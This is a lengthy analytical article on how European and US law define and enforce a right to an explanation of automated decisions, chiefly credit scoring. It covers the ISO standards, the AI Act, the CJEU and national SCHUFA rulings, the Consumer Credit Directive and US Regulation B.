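Some of the gaps have since closed. When the review appeared, the IEEE guide was overdue, and TS 6254 and 12792 were still in preparation. All three now exist. In January 2023, 20 experts at a British workshop discussed the definitions of explainability, interpretability and transparency, and prepared a written contribution for the ISO/IEC subcommittee. The final AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and it is up to the courts to decide what that right means. But the new ISO texts added definitions without removing the old ones, so the reviewers' complaint about definitions still holds.

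### What a harmonised standard would change

Under the AI Act, a company can follow any standard, but only a *harmonised standard* gives it a legal advantage. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one, and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. A regulator may still dispute this, but the company does not have to work out for itself what the Act's general terms require.

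The ISO texts don't give a company that uses them any presumption of conformity, even where Europe has adopted them. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is an unaltered copy of 22989, and Europe adopted 12792 unaltered too. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, must give both the status of national standards and withdraw any that conflict, which spreads a common vocabulary.

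The Act requires a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring system that a lender builds for its own use, to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. A harmonised standard could specify what the lender's staff need for this, such as a list of contributions to each score or a tool for changing the inputs. Without one, the lender might decide that a Shapley report was enough and a regulator might disagree, and each could cite an official definition.

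The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which will not apply to uses such as credit scoring until December 2027. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

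The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency and human oversight among the areas in which the Commission asked for standards. The list has no separate entry for explainability, so any requirements for explanation in the harmonised standards will probably appear under those two headings.

### The drafts on transparency and human oversight

CEN and CENELEC have repeatedly rearranged this work. An early draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one part, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards institute. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) described a separate part covering both transparency and human oversight. By July, each of the three subjects had its own part, and all three parts were still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's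 standards authorities.

The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was the first of the three to go out for comment, in May 2026. The human oversight part followed in August, and the German standards body DIN gave 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. Any interested party in a member country may comment at this stage without belonging to its national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The text can still change because the comments have to be resolved.

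The oversight draft includes explanation mainly as help for staff. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", which covers support and training material for the people designated to oversee a system. Other clauses cover how these people can disregard, override or reverse an output, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Testing for this bias is sensible, given the evidence that an interpretable model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. No heading mentions explanations for the person affected by a decision.

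The transparency part could do more to settle the vocabulary. The published scope of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* includes terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency, but does not mention explainability. The drafters could include explainability under transparency, as recital 27 does, or treat it separately, as ISO does. Either way, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It could specify what a supplier should give a lender and still leave open what the lender should tell a refused applicant.

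CEN and CENELEC also plan a report that will bring together the key terms and explain how the standards fit with each other and with the Act. The summary of CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative, so a company will gain no presumption of conformity by adopting its definitions.

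## How have European courts read the right to an explanation?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and never uses the word "explainability". Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, if it makes certain automated decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed over whether this phrase entitled a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal or only to an outline of the system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, held that it includes an explanation of the person's own result. Courts in Austria and Germany have since set conditions for using the right that many people will not meet.

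### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender, for example, can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list explanation among these safeguards. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding.

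Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, nevertheless expected the new law to let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it would not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of a system's general functionality from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. The lender in the example could tell applicants before deciding that its formula counts income, missed payments and time in the job, but it could tell an applicant that two missed payments took 2.0 points off their score only after the decision.

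The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in three places. Articles 13 and 14 require it around the time an organisation obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything, so the phrase can hardly refer to the reasons for a decision there. Article 15 has the same wording, but people can use it at any time. All three also require information on the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which sounds like a forecast. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that Article 15, like the other two, covered only how the system works. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting explanation among the binding safeguards but had left it in the non-binding recital.

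Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information should count as meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the system and the decision could be separated so easily, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went in can work out the result. This is possible with the four-number loan formula but not, in any useful sense, with a network of 330 million parameters.

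Quoting the law could not settle the dispute, because the same six words supported both readings. Parliament and the member states had agreed on the phrase but not on what a refused applicant would receive.

### When is a score a decision?

Credit bureaus argued more simply that they made no decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a loan applicant in Germany, OQ, who was turned down after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a probability and that its customers decided what to do with it. Hesse's data protection authority took no further action, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

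Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that a credit bureau's score meets these conditions if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

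The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank for the logic behind the score, but banks generally don't have that information. SCHUFA has it but would not have had to disclose it to OQ. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and the Court dealt with it by placing the duty to disclose on the firm that holds the information.

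"Draws strongly" is vague too. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it. A loan officer who reads the score alongside payslips and a letter about a hospital stay may not. If the officer doesn't, the applicant has no right under Article 15 to learn the logic behind the score. Applicants can seldom tell how the lender used the score.

The Wiesbaden court later found that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors led to a consumer's score of 85.96% and how it weighted them, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA disclose more.

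### What an explanation must contain

The leading case on the content of the right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. When CK asked how the bureau had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand the score. The bureau provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the bureau had complied.

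CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau should hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when a lender treats all incomes between 25,000 and 35,000 euros alike

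The expert also wanted to check these answers by having the bureau list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that these would be other consumers' scores. There was good reason for suspicion because CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, and this was hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month.

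Most of the expert's list would tell CK how the system worked but leave CK to do the calculations. The Court required an explanation that was easier to use. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a bureau must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely sending them an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

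To reach this result, the CJEU compared translations of the disputed phrase, since every official language version of an EU law has equal force. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", the Romanian has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful, relevant, important and intelligible. The judges also reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

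Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument from purpose in 2017, and they were right on this point. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had also warned that any right to an explanation would apply only to the narrow class of decisions covered by Article 22. That warning has largely proved correct, and courts have decided most of the later cases on that limit.

For the lender in the example, the ruling makes some refusal letters risky. A letter containing only the formula would baffle many applicants. A letter containing only "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" would be clear, but the applicant would not learn that income and time in the job also counted. The safest letter would list the three inputs, each one's effect on the score, and the counterfactual. A lender with a large network would find this harder. The phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out reasons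 that are plausible but false, so a counterfactual checked against the model would be safer than a LIME approximation. The Court did not decide how closely an approximation must match the model.

The ruling also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A bureau that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court would therefore see the expert's list of other people's scores before CK saw any of it. This review partly answers Busuioc and colleagues' complaint that nobody checks a firm's explanations, although they would dislike the confidentiality.

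### Austria requires an actual decision

On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, ruled on a request that a man had made to a credit bureau in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his credit rating two years earlier. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or instalments if their rating was poor. The data protection authority and a lower court both held that the bureau owed him an explanation, because its ratings were decisive in how companies treated their customers.

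The bureau appealed, asking whether the right required a concrete decision or whether it was enough that the bureau might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the bureau and said its own case law on the point was settled. It held that the mere possibility of an automated decision was not enough, and that the lower court had never established that the company had made one about this man or how it had affected him. More than five years after his request, the judges overturned the ruling that had favoured him.

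The weakness of this approach is that the applicant has to prove something that only the company can see. A shop that removes "pay by invoice" from the checkout page sends no refusal letter, so the customer may not realise that anyone made a decision. The customer still has to show that there was a decision before learning the reason for it.

### Germany makes the decision easier to prove

Four months later Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced the same problem in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). SCHUFA had written to each claimant in 2023. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters listed the data on file and the scores SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months, with the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. In October 2025 the Higher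 Regional Court in Dresden largely agreed with them.

The Federal Court set those judgments aside on 21 October 2026, so SCHUFA won all four appeals and need not disclose anything more for now. But the written reasons, which are almost identical in the four cases, are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). If a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining this would reveal a protected algorithm.

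This is a marked change for SCHUFA. In 2014, before the GDPR, the same court protected the score formula and the weighting as trade secrets. According to Blasek (2025), people still typically received their scores last year, along with a lot of general information and the rough type of method, such as logistic regression, but not the weight of each item. SCHUFA may still be able to protect particular details if it identifies them and lets a court weigh the competing interests.

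In the loan example, a table in the style of the 2023 letters might rate the applicant's payment history "high risk" and their income "medium risk". It would not give the weights, such as each missed payment cancelling out 20,000 euros of income, or show whether the payment history alone was enough for a refusal. The Federal Court found that the 2023 letters would not be sufficient if the claimants have the right (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*), but it left the Dresden court to decide exactly what a sufficient answer must contain.

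Claimants must first show that they have the right, and the court made this considerably easier. If a consumer shows that a company received the score and made an unfavourable decision at about the same time, courts will now presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule", with the score as the lightning and the refusal as the thunder. Some German courts had previously put the full burden of proof on consumers, partly because credit bureaus could not see how banks made their decisions either. The Federal Court named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

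This evidence has two parts, the score and the refusal. Consumers can find the first in SCHUFA's own letters, which give the date of each score it passed to a company. The letters covered only the previous twelve months, so it makes sense to request one soon after being turned down. SCHUFA can probably still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the bank refused because of low income. The German rule would have helped the Austrian mail-order customer little, because he had evidence of a score but nobody had established that he was refused.

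The judgments also limit what the claimants can get in two ways. The court doubted that the right covers the *base score*, because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves and no company sees it or can rely on it. The judges also found two of the claimants' requests too vague and sent them back for rewording, even though the claimants' complaint was that they didn't know how the system worked.

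### Should people have to wait for a refusal?

Hubrig welcomes the easier standard of proof but calls the rest of the German ruling a disastrous change of direction. Hubrig argues that the right of access was supposed to give people control over information about themselves, and that the court has reduced it to a way of limiting damage after the fact. Under the ruling, someone planning to rent a flat next spring cannot find out how the score works until they have missed out on the flat.

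The GDPR's text gives this objection some support. Recital 63 says the purpose of access is to let people "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing", which they might reasonably want to do before it harms them. Article 15(1)(h) also requires information about the logic involved "at least" for automated decision-making under Article 22, which could mean that other cases count as well. The courts' reading is still more natural, because the provision clearly imposes the duty only for Article 22 decisions. It also fits the facts of the CJEU's cases, where both OQ and CK had been turned down.

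Having to wait for a decision matters less for errors in the data, because people can obtain a copy of their data under Article 15(3) at any time. Someone could find another person's missed payment on their file before applying for a loan and have it corrected, but they would not know how many points the mistake had taken off their score.

SCHUFA has since replaced the model behind the 2023 letters with the twelve-criterion score whose points it publishes. The court's reasoning applies to any bureau or model because it was interpreting the GDPR, though some Germans dismissed the judgments as out of date after the change. Germany also has a new scoring rule, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which responds to the OQ case and took effect on 20 November 2026. If a score is itself an automated decision, a bureau needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and a national law can supply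 one. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim, but complained in February that the draft failed to create legal certainty and banned all use of address data.

### A new right for people who apply for credit

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants in the EU a broader right. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

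The Directive's right to an explanation avoids the two conditions that caused most of the trouble under the GDPR. The decision doesn't have to be based solely on automated processing, so the right applies even if a loan officer was involved, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a score was decisive. Someone who got the loan could also ask for an explanation. The Directive covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. It would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not credit.

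The duty falls on the lender, which brings back the gap that concerned the CJEU in 2023. A bank that relies on a SCHUFA score must explain the logic of an assessment that SCHUFA partly calculated. It could pass on whatever the bureau tells it, but "you had a low score" explains very little. Banks will probably need contracts that require bureaus to supply reasons with their scores. An applicant who gets an uninformative answer could also ask the bureau for an explanation under the GDPR, if the score was decisive.

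### The AI Act's right is mostly on hold

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists these systems, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits.

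Like the Directive, Article 86 can apply even when the AI output is not the sole basis of the decision. This matters most outside lending. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking of candidates and then rejects one of them, the GDPR may not entitle that candidate to an explanation, but Article 86 would. It will add less for loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also covers only AI systems, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

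| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation that makes the decision, including a bureau whose score is decisive | The lender | The deployer |
| What triggers the right | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A decision based on a high-risk AI system that the person considers harmful |
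| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| In effect since | 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably not before December 2027 |

The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain because of how the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Under Article 113, most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that wording, the right to an explanation has formally applied since August.

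Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Annex III refers to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the rule that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and without it nobody could say which ones. This weakens any argument that being listed in Annex III is enough to trigger Article 86. Even after December 2027, lenders may owe no explanation for older systems, because the Act generally excludes high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly.

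Article 13 is in Section 2, so it is clearly postponed. It requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, and it obliges suppliers to provide instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Lenders have had to explain automated credit assessments to consumers since November 2026, but for another year the AI Act will not oblige the firms that sell them scoring models to provide the information they need. Until then, a lender that buys a model has to negotiate for that information.

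### Could changes to the GDPR weaken the right?

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would not change the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", so the CJEU's interpretation of it would still apply.

The proposal also rewrites Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and specifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify solely automated decisions. Applicants would keep the right to an explanation, and it might apply to slightly more decisions because more would be solely automated.

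The greater danger is that the proposal would also let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant usually wants an explanation to get a loan or prepare a lawsuit, and a bureau could try to call either an abuse. That argument should fail, since the CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions. But an applicant might have to go to court to establish this, and the four claimants against SCHUFA are still waiting for their explanations three years after the letters they complained about.

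## Can law and engineering work without a shared definition?

A lawyer who asks for an explanation of a refused loan and an engineer who supplies one may not notice that they mean different things by the word. The misunderstanding often comes out only when a customer complains or a regulator asks for something nobody recorded. Some researchers hope to prevent this by agreeing on a definition. Others would leave its meaning open, or write legal duties that don't depend on the word.

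### What the confusion costs

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of explainability and contestability in public-sector AI, quotes people who have had to work across professions. One said that "explainable AI does not fit into the justification of legal decisions". Another found it hard to explain what explainability means to people outside the technical field. A third complained that technical explanations were often missing only because nobody had thought about them at the start. This problem is the hardest to fix, because a lender that kept no record of an applicant's data cannot rerun the case later, whichever definition of explainability a court adopts.

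Lawyers may also fail to recognise engineers' explanations as explanations. Górski reports that tax lawyers found the output of technical explanation methods completely unlike the explanations they were used to. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes that professions disagree about which information from an AI system counts as an explanation. It recommends that mixed teams study lawsuits and databases of AI-related harm, then test whether explanations help people act on a decision or contest it. Zhong observes that inconsistent vocabulary also makes it harder for researchers to compare and evaluate explanation methods.

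A 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that research on law and explainable AI mostly fails to connect the two, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Differences in vocabulary are unlikely to be the only cause. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, an earlier paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), examined what an explanation would need under several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of people who manage a company for others. It concluded that each area requires different properties and that no current method fully meets the requirements. The biggest gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how confident anyone can be in an explanation. A shared definition would not close those gaps, though it might make them easier to see.

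### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

An engineer who has to comply with the AI Act needs to know which explanation method to use. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, mapped legal requirements for explanations onto technical ones. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, then scored particular methods. They reviewed 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 methods, and selected ten prominent ones, including LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals.

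The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only inputs that influenced the result, leaves out none that did, and gives the model's full rationale. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether an explanation is hard to manipulate. Complexity covers brevity and level of detail. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature. The scores rank these ten methods only against each other.

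A legal expert on the team then read the Act and decided which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, the right of a person affected by a decision, the team required both accuracy about which inputs mattered and stability. They also required brevity, and resistance to manipulation in part. They did not require the model's full rationale or a high level of detail. The score for a method is

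average over the required groups of [sum of (λ × mark ÷ 5) ÷ sum of λ]

The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that is partly required. SHAP gets 5 and 5 for the two required kinds of faithfulness, so its result for that group is 1.0. It gets 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which makes 0.8, and 3 for brevity, which makes 0.6. The average is 0.80, the highest of the ten. The same arithmetic gives these results for two other methods:

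| Required by Article 86 | SHAP | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Robustness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Brevity | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they moved every weight λ up or down by as much as 0.2.

### Where the definition enters the calculation

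That test varied the weight of each property but not the list of properties, which depends on what the researchers think an explanation is. They found at least five definitions in the literature and chose one from ordinary-language philosophy, under which explanations are "answers to implicit or explicit questions that facilitate understanding". They preferred it because the law does not usually require an explanation to fit one person's way of thinking (a company may address the average customer, for example) or to be purely about causes.

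This is a sensible choice, but another definition would have led to a different table. A researcher who followed Miller, for example, might add a fourth group for whether the explanation shows why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it. Suppose DiCE got 5 for this and SHAP got 1, because SHAP compares the applicant with an average. SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.65, DiCE's would rise to 0.75, and the lender would be advised to use counterfactuals.

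DiCE also loses marks for stability because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs. Wachter and colleagues, who wanted people to receive several counterfactuals, might regard some of that variety as useful. Sokol and Flach would not accept marks taken from the technical literature, since for them a method explains something only if its intended readers come to understand it. The study also leaves out models that people can follow directly, so the four-number loan formula has no score. Someone who shares Rudin's view would prefer such a model to any of the ten methods compared.

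The marks also depend on how each criterion is defined. SHAP gets perfect marks for faithfulness, defined as crediting the inputs that influenced the result. That definition does not cover whether a reader can tell if raising an input would raise the score, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved SHAP cannot guarantee. The 4 for stability assumes a fixed model, but Caraker and colleagues found that SHAP's rankings can reverse when a lender retrains the model on the same data.

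The legal reading also involves judgement. Article 86 requires an account of the "main elements of the decision", which can reasonably be read as not requiring a full rationale. But the team also says the article is meant to enable people to exercise further rights, such as contesting the decision, and none of the seven properties measures whether an explanation does that.

### An engineer can succeed and still leave the applicant stuck

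Suppose a lender uses a neural network, picks SHAP because it scored highest, and sends the refused applicant this report: income −0.5, missed payments −1.5, years in the job −0.2. The engineer who set it up has done careful work. The report is brief and shows the inputs that mattered.

Suppose one of the two missed payments on file belongs to someone else. The report helps a little by drawing attention to the payment record. But it doesn't state how many missed payments the lender counted, so the applicant may not realise there is a mistake. If the applicant does find out, the lender can reply that it would have refused the loan anyway. With the short formula, the applicant could disprove this by redoing the sum. With the network, the −1.5 doesn't show what removing one missed payment would do, and only the lender can run the case again.

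The applicant may instead accept the record and argue that two small missed payments should not outweigh a steady income. The report does not include the lender's reasons for giving the missed payments so much weight, which is part of what Górski means by calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The engineer could add the recorded data, a rerun of the corrected case and the evidence behind the weighting without much difficulty, but the definition they were working to did not require any of these.

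### The case for leaving the words open

This does not necessarily mean that legislators should define explainability. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin and colleagues argued in 2020 that the right level of explanation depends on the circumstances. In their three-step method, an organisation first considers the audience, the setting, the potential harm and the applicable law. It then looks at the available technical tools, and finally chooses how much local and global explanation to provide, taking the costs into account. They identify seven kinds of cost and hold that an explanation is socially useful only if its total benefits exceed them. The same explanation may be justified after a fatal accident but not after a poor film recommendation.

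Legislators also have reason to be cautious because technology changes. If a 2016 law had defined an explanation as a list of input weights, the definition would suit a credit score but make little sense for a language model that reads a letter from the applicant. Standards bodies can revise their definitions faster than parliaments can, and even they have ended up with two definitions in force at once. The 2024 finding that each area of law needs different properties also supports keeping terms open. A company director deciding whether to trust an AI system's advice needs to know how reliable it is, but a refused applicant may not, so a single definition could easily serve one of them badly.

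Courts can work out what an open phrase requires by deciding disputes, as the CJEU did for the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) found that neither the regulation nor the legal commentaries on it specified what this information should be. The Court's 2025 answer drew on an actual refusal and was more practical than anything legislators had agreed on.

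But the GDPR had applied for nearly seven years by then. Lenders had to build systems in the meantime, and people had to go to court to find out what they were owed. Few people would litigate for years over a small phone contract, as CK did, so the questions that reach a court may not be the ones that matter to most applicants. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that specifying a legal duty in advance is more worthwhile when the same situation arises often, because writing a precise rule once avoids having to interpret a vague one repeatedly. Loan refusals are very frequent and similar to one another, so this reasoning favors a specific rule for them. The argument for open terms is much stronger for new or unusual systems.

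Leaving the definition open also creates a problem for engineers, who can't add a record to a decision made three years ago. A legislator could leave the content of explanations open and still require organisations to keep the data, the model version and the result of each decision. That would at least preserve what a court might later ask for.

### US credit law asks for reasons

statworx's *The Role of Explainable AI (XAI) in EU Law Compliance* (2025), an interview with Dubovitskaya, who is a law professor, reports the view that the law wants the main factors and their weights, not the whole algorithm. If so, a law could simply ask for the factors. US credit law has done roughly this since the 1970s, without using the word "explainability".

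Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "specific reasons" or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must state the principal reasons, and citing its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

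The regulation comes with a sample form that lists about two dozen reasons for lenders to tick. The applicant in the loan example might get a form with ticks next to "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Other reasons on the list include length of employment, bankruptcy, and income the lender was unable to verify. The form also has a space for reasons not on the list.

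The official commentary on the regulation settles some points that researchers still argue about. A lender that uses a scoring system may give as reasons only factors that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal one. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see the connection with creditworthiness. Giving a plausible substitute is therefore unlawful, although it could count as an explanation under the ISO specification TS 6254. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

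The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders could not lawfully use technology for credit decisions if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's complexity was no excuse. This restricted black boxes without defining them, because the test was whether the lender could produce the reasons.

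The 2023 circular dealt with the sample form. Lenders had begun to use data that the form's list of reasons did not cover, and some might tick the nearest box. The Bureau thought that if a lender relied on a model to refuse someone because of their profession, "income insufficient" would probably not be an accurate reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the lender should tell the customer which details of their shopping led to the cut.

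In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and its commentary remained. A lender that ticks "income insufficient" when its model relied on the applicant's profession is still giving a false reason, and the applicant can still sue. But lenders no longer have a clear official statement of how the old rule applies to new models, and the Bureau is less likely to enforce the rule on applicants' behalf. A lender can now more easily argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough.

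This approach gives applicants something definite, and it works for both the short formula and the network. A court can also check compliance by comparing the stated reasons with the model, although it may need an expert to do so. However, the word "principal" is still vague, because the lender's choice of comparison group can change the main reason, as it did in the loan example. The notice also doesn't have to include the change that would have led to approval or the evidence for treating a factor as important.

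A specific list is also easy for a legislature to repeal. Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have extended something like the credit rule to employment, housing, insurance and other important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, a deployer would have had to state the principal reasons, how the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used, and to offer a chance to correct the data and to appeal. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued in April to block it. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 on 9 May, which repeals and replaces the act. Because the act was replaced before it took effect, no applicant received a statement of reasons under it. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027.

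### Asking what the explanation is for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks the search for a better definition is a mistake. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few rules, captures it. People usually want interpretability as a means to another end, such as showing that a decision was justified or did not discriminate. Describing the problem as a lack of interpretability assumes one solution and obscures the others. Krishnan would discuss those ends directly wherever possible.

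Applied to the refused loan, this gives a different answer for each purpose:

- If the applicant suspects a mistake on file, a copy of the data may be enough.
- If they suspect sex discrimination, they need a comparison of how the lender treats men and women, and perhaps a rerun of their own case with the recorded sex changed.
- If they think missed payments should not count so heavily, the lender should produce evidence that missed payments predict default.
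- If they want a loan next year, they need a counterfactual that they can act on.

Only the last of these looks much like what researchers call an explanation, and an engineer told to make the network interpretable might not have thought of the others. Krishnan's approach also makes failure easier to recognise, because it is easier to settle whether an applicant received a copy of the data than whether a lender's network is interpretable.

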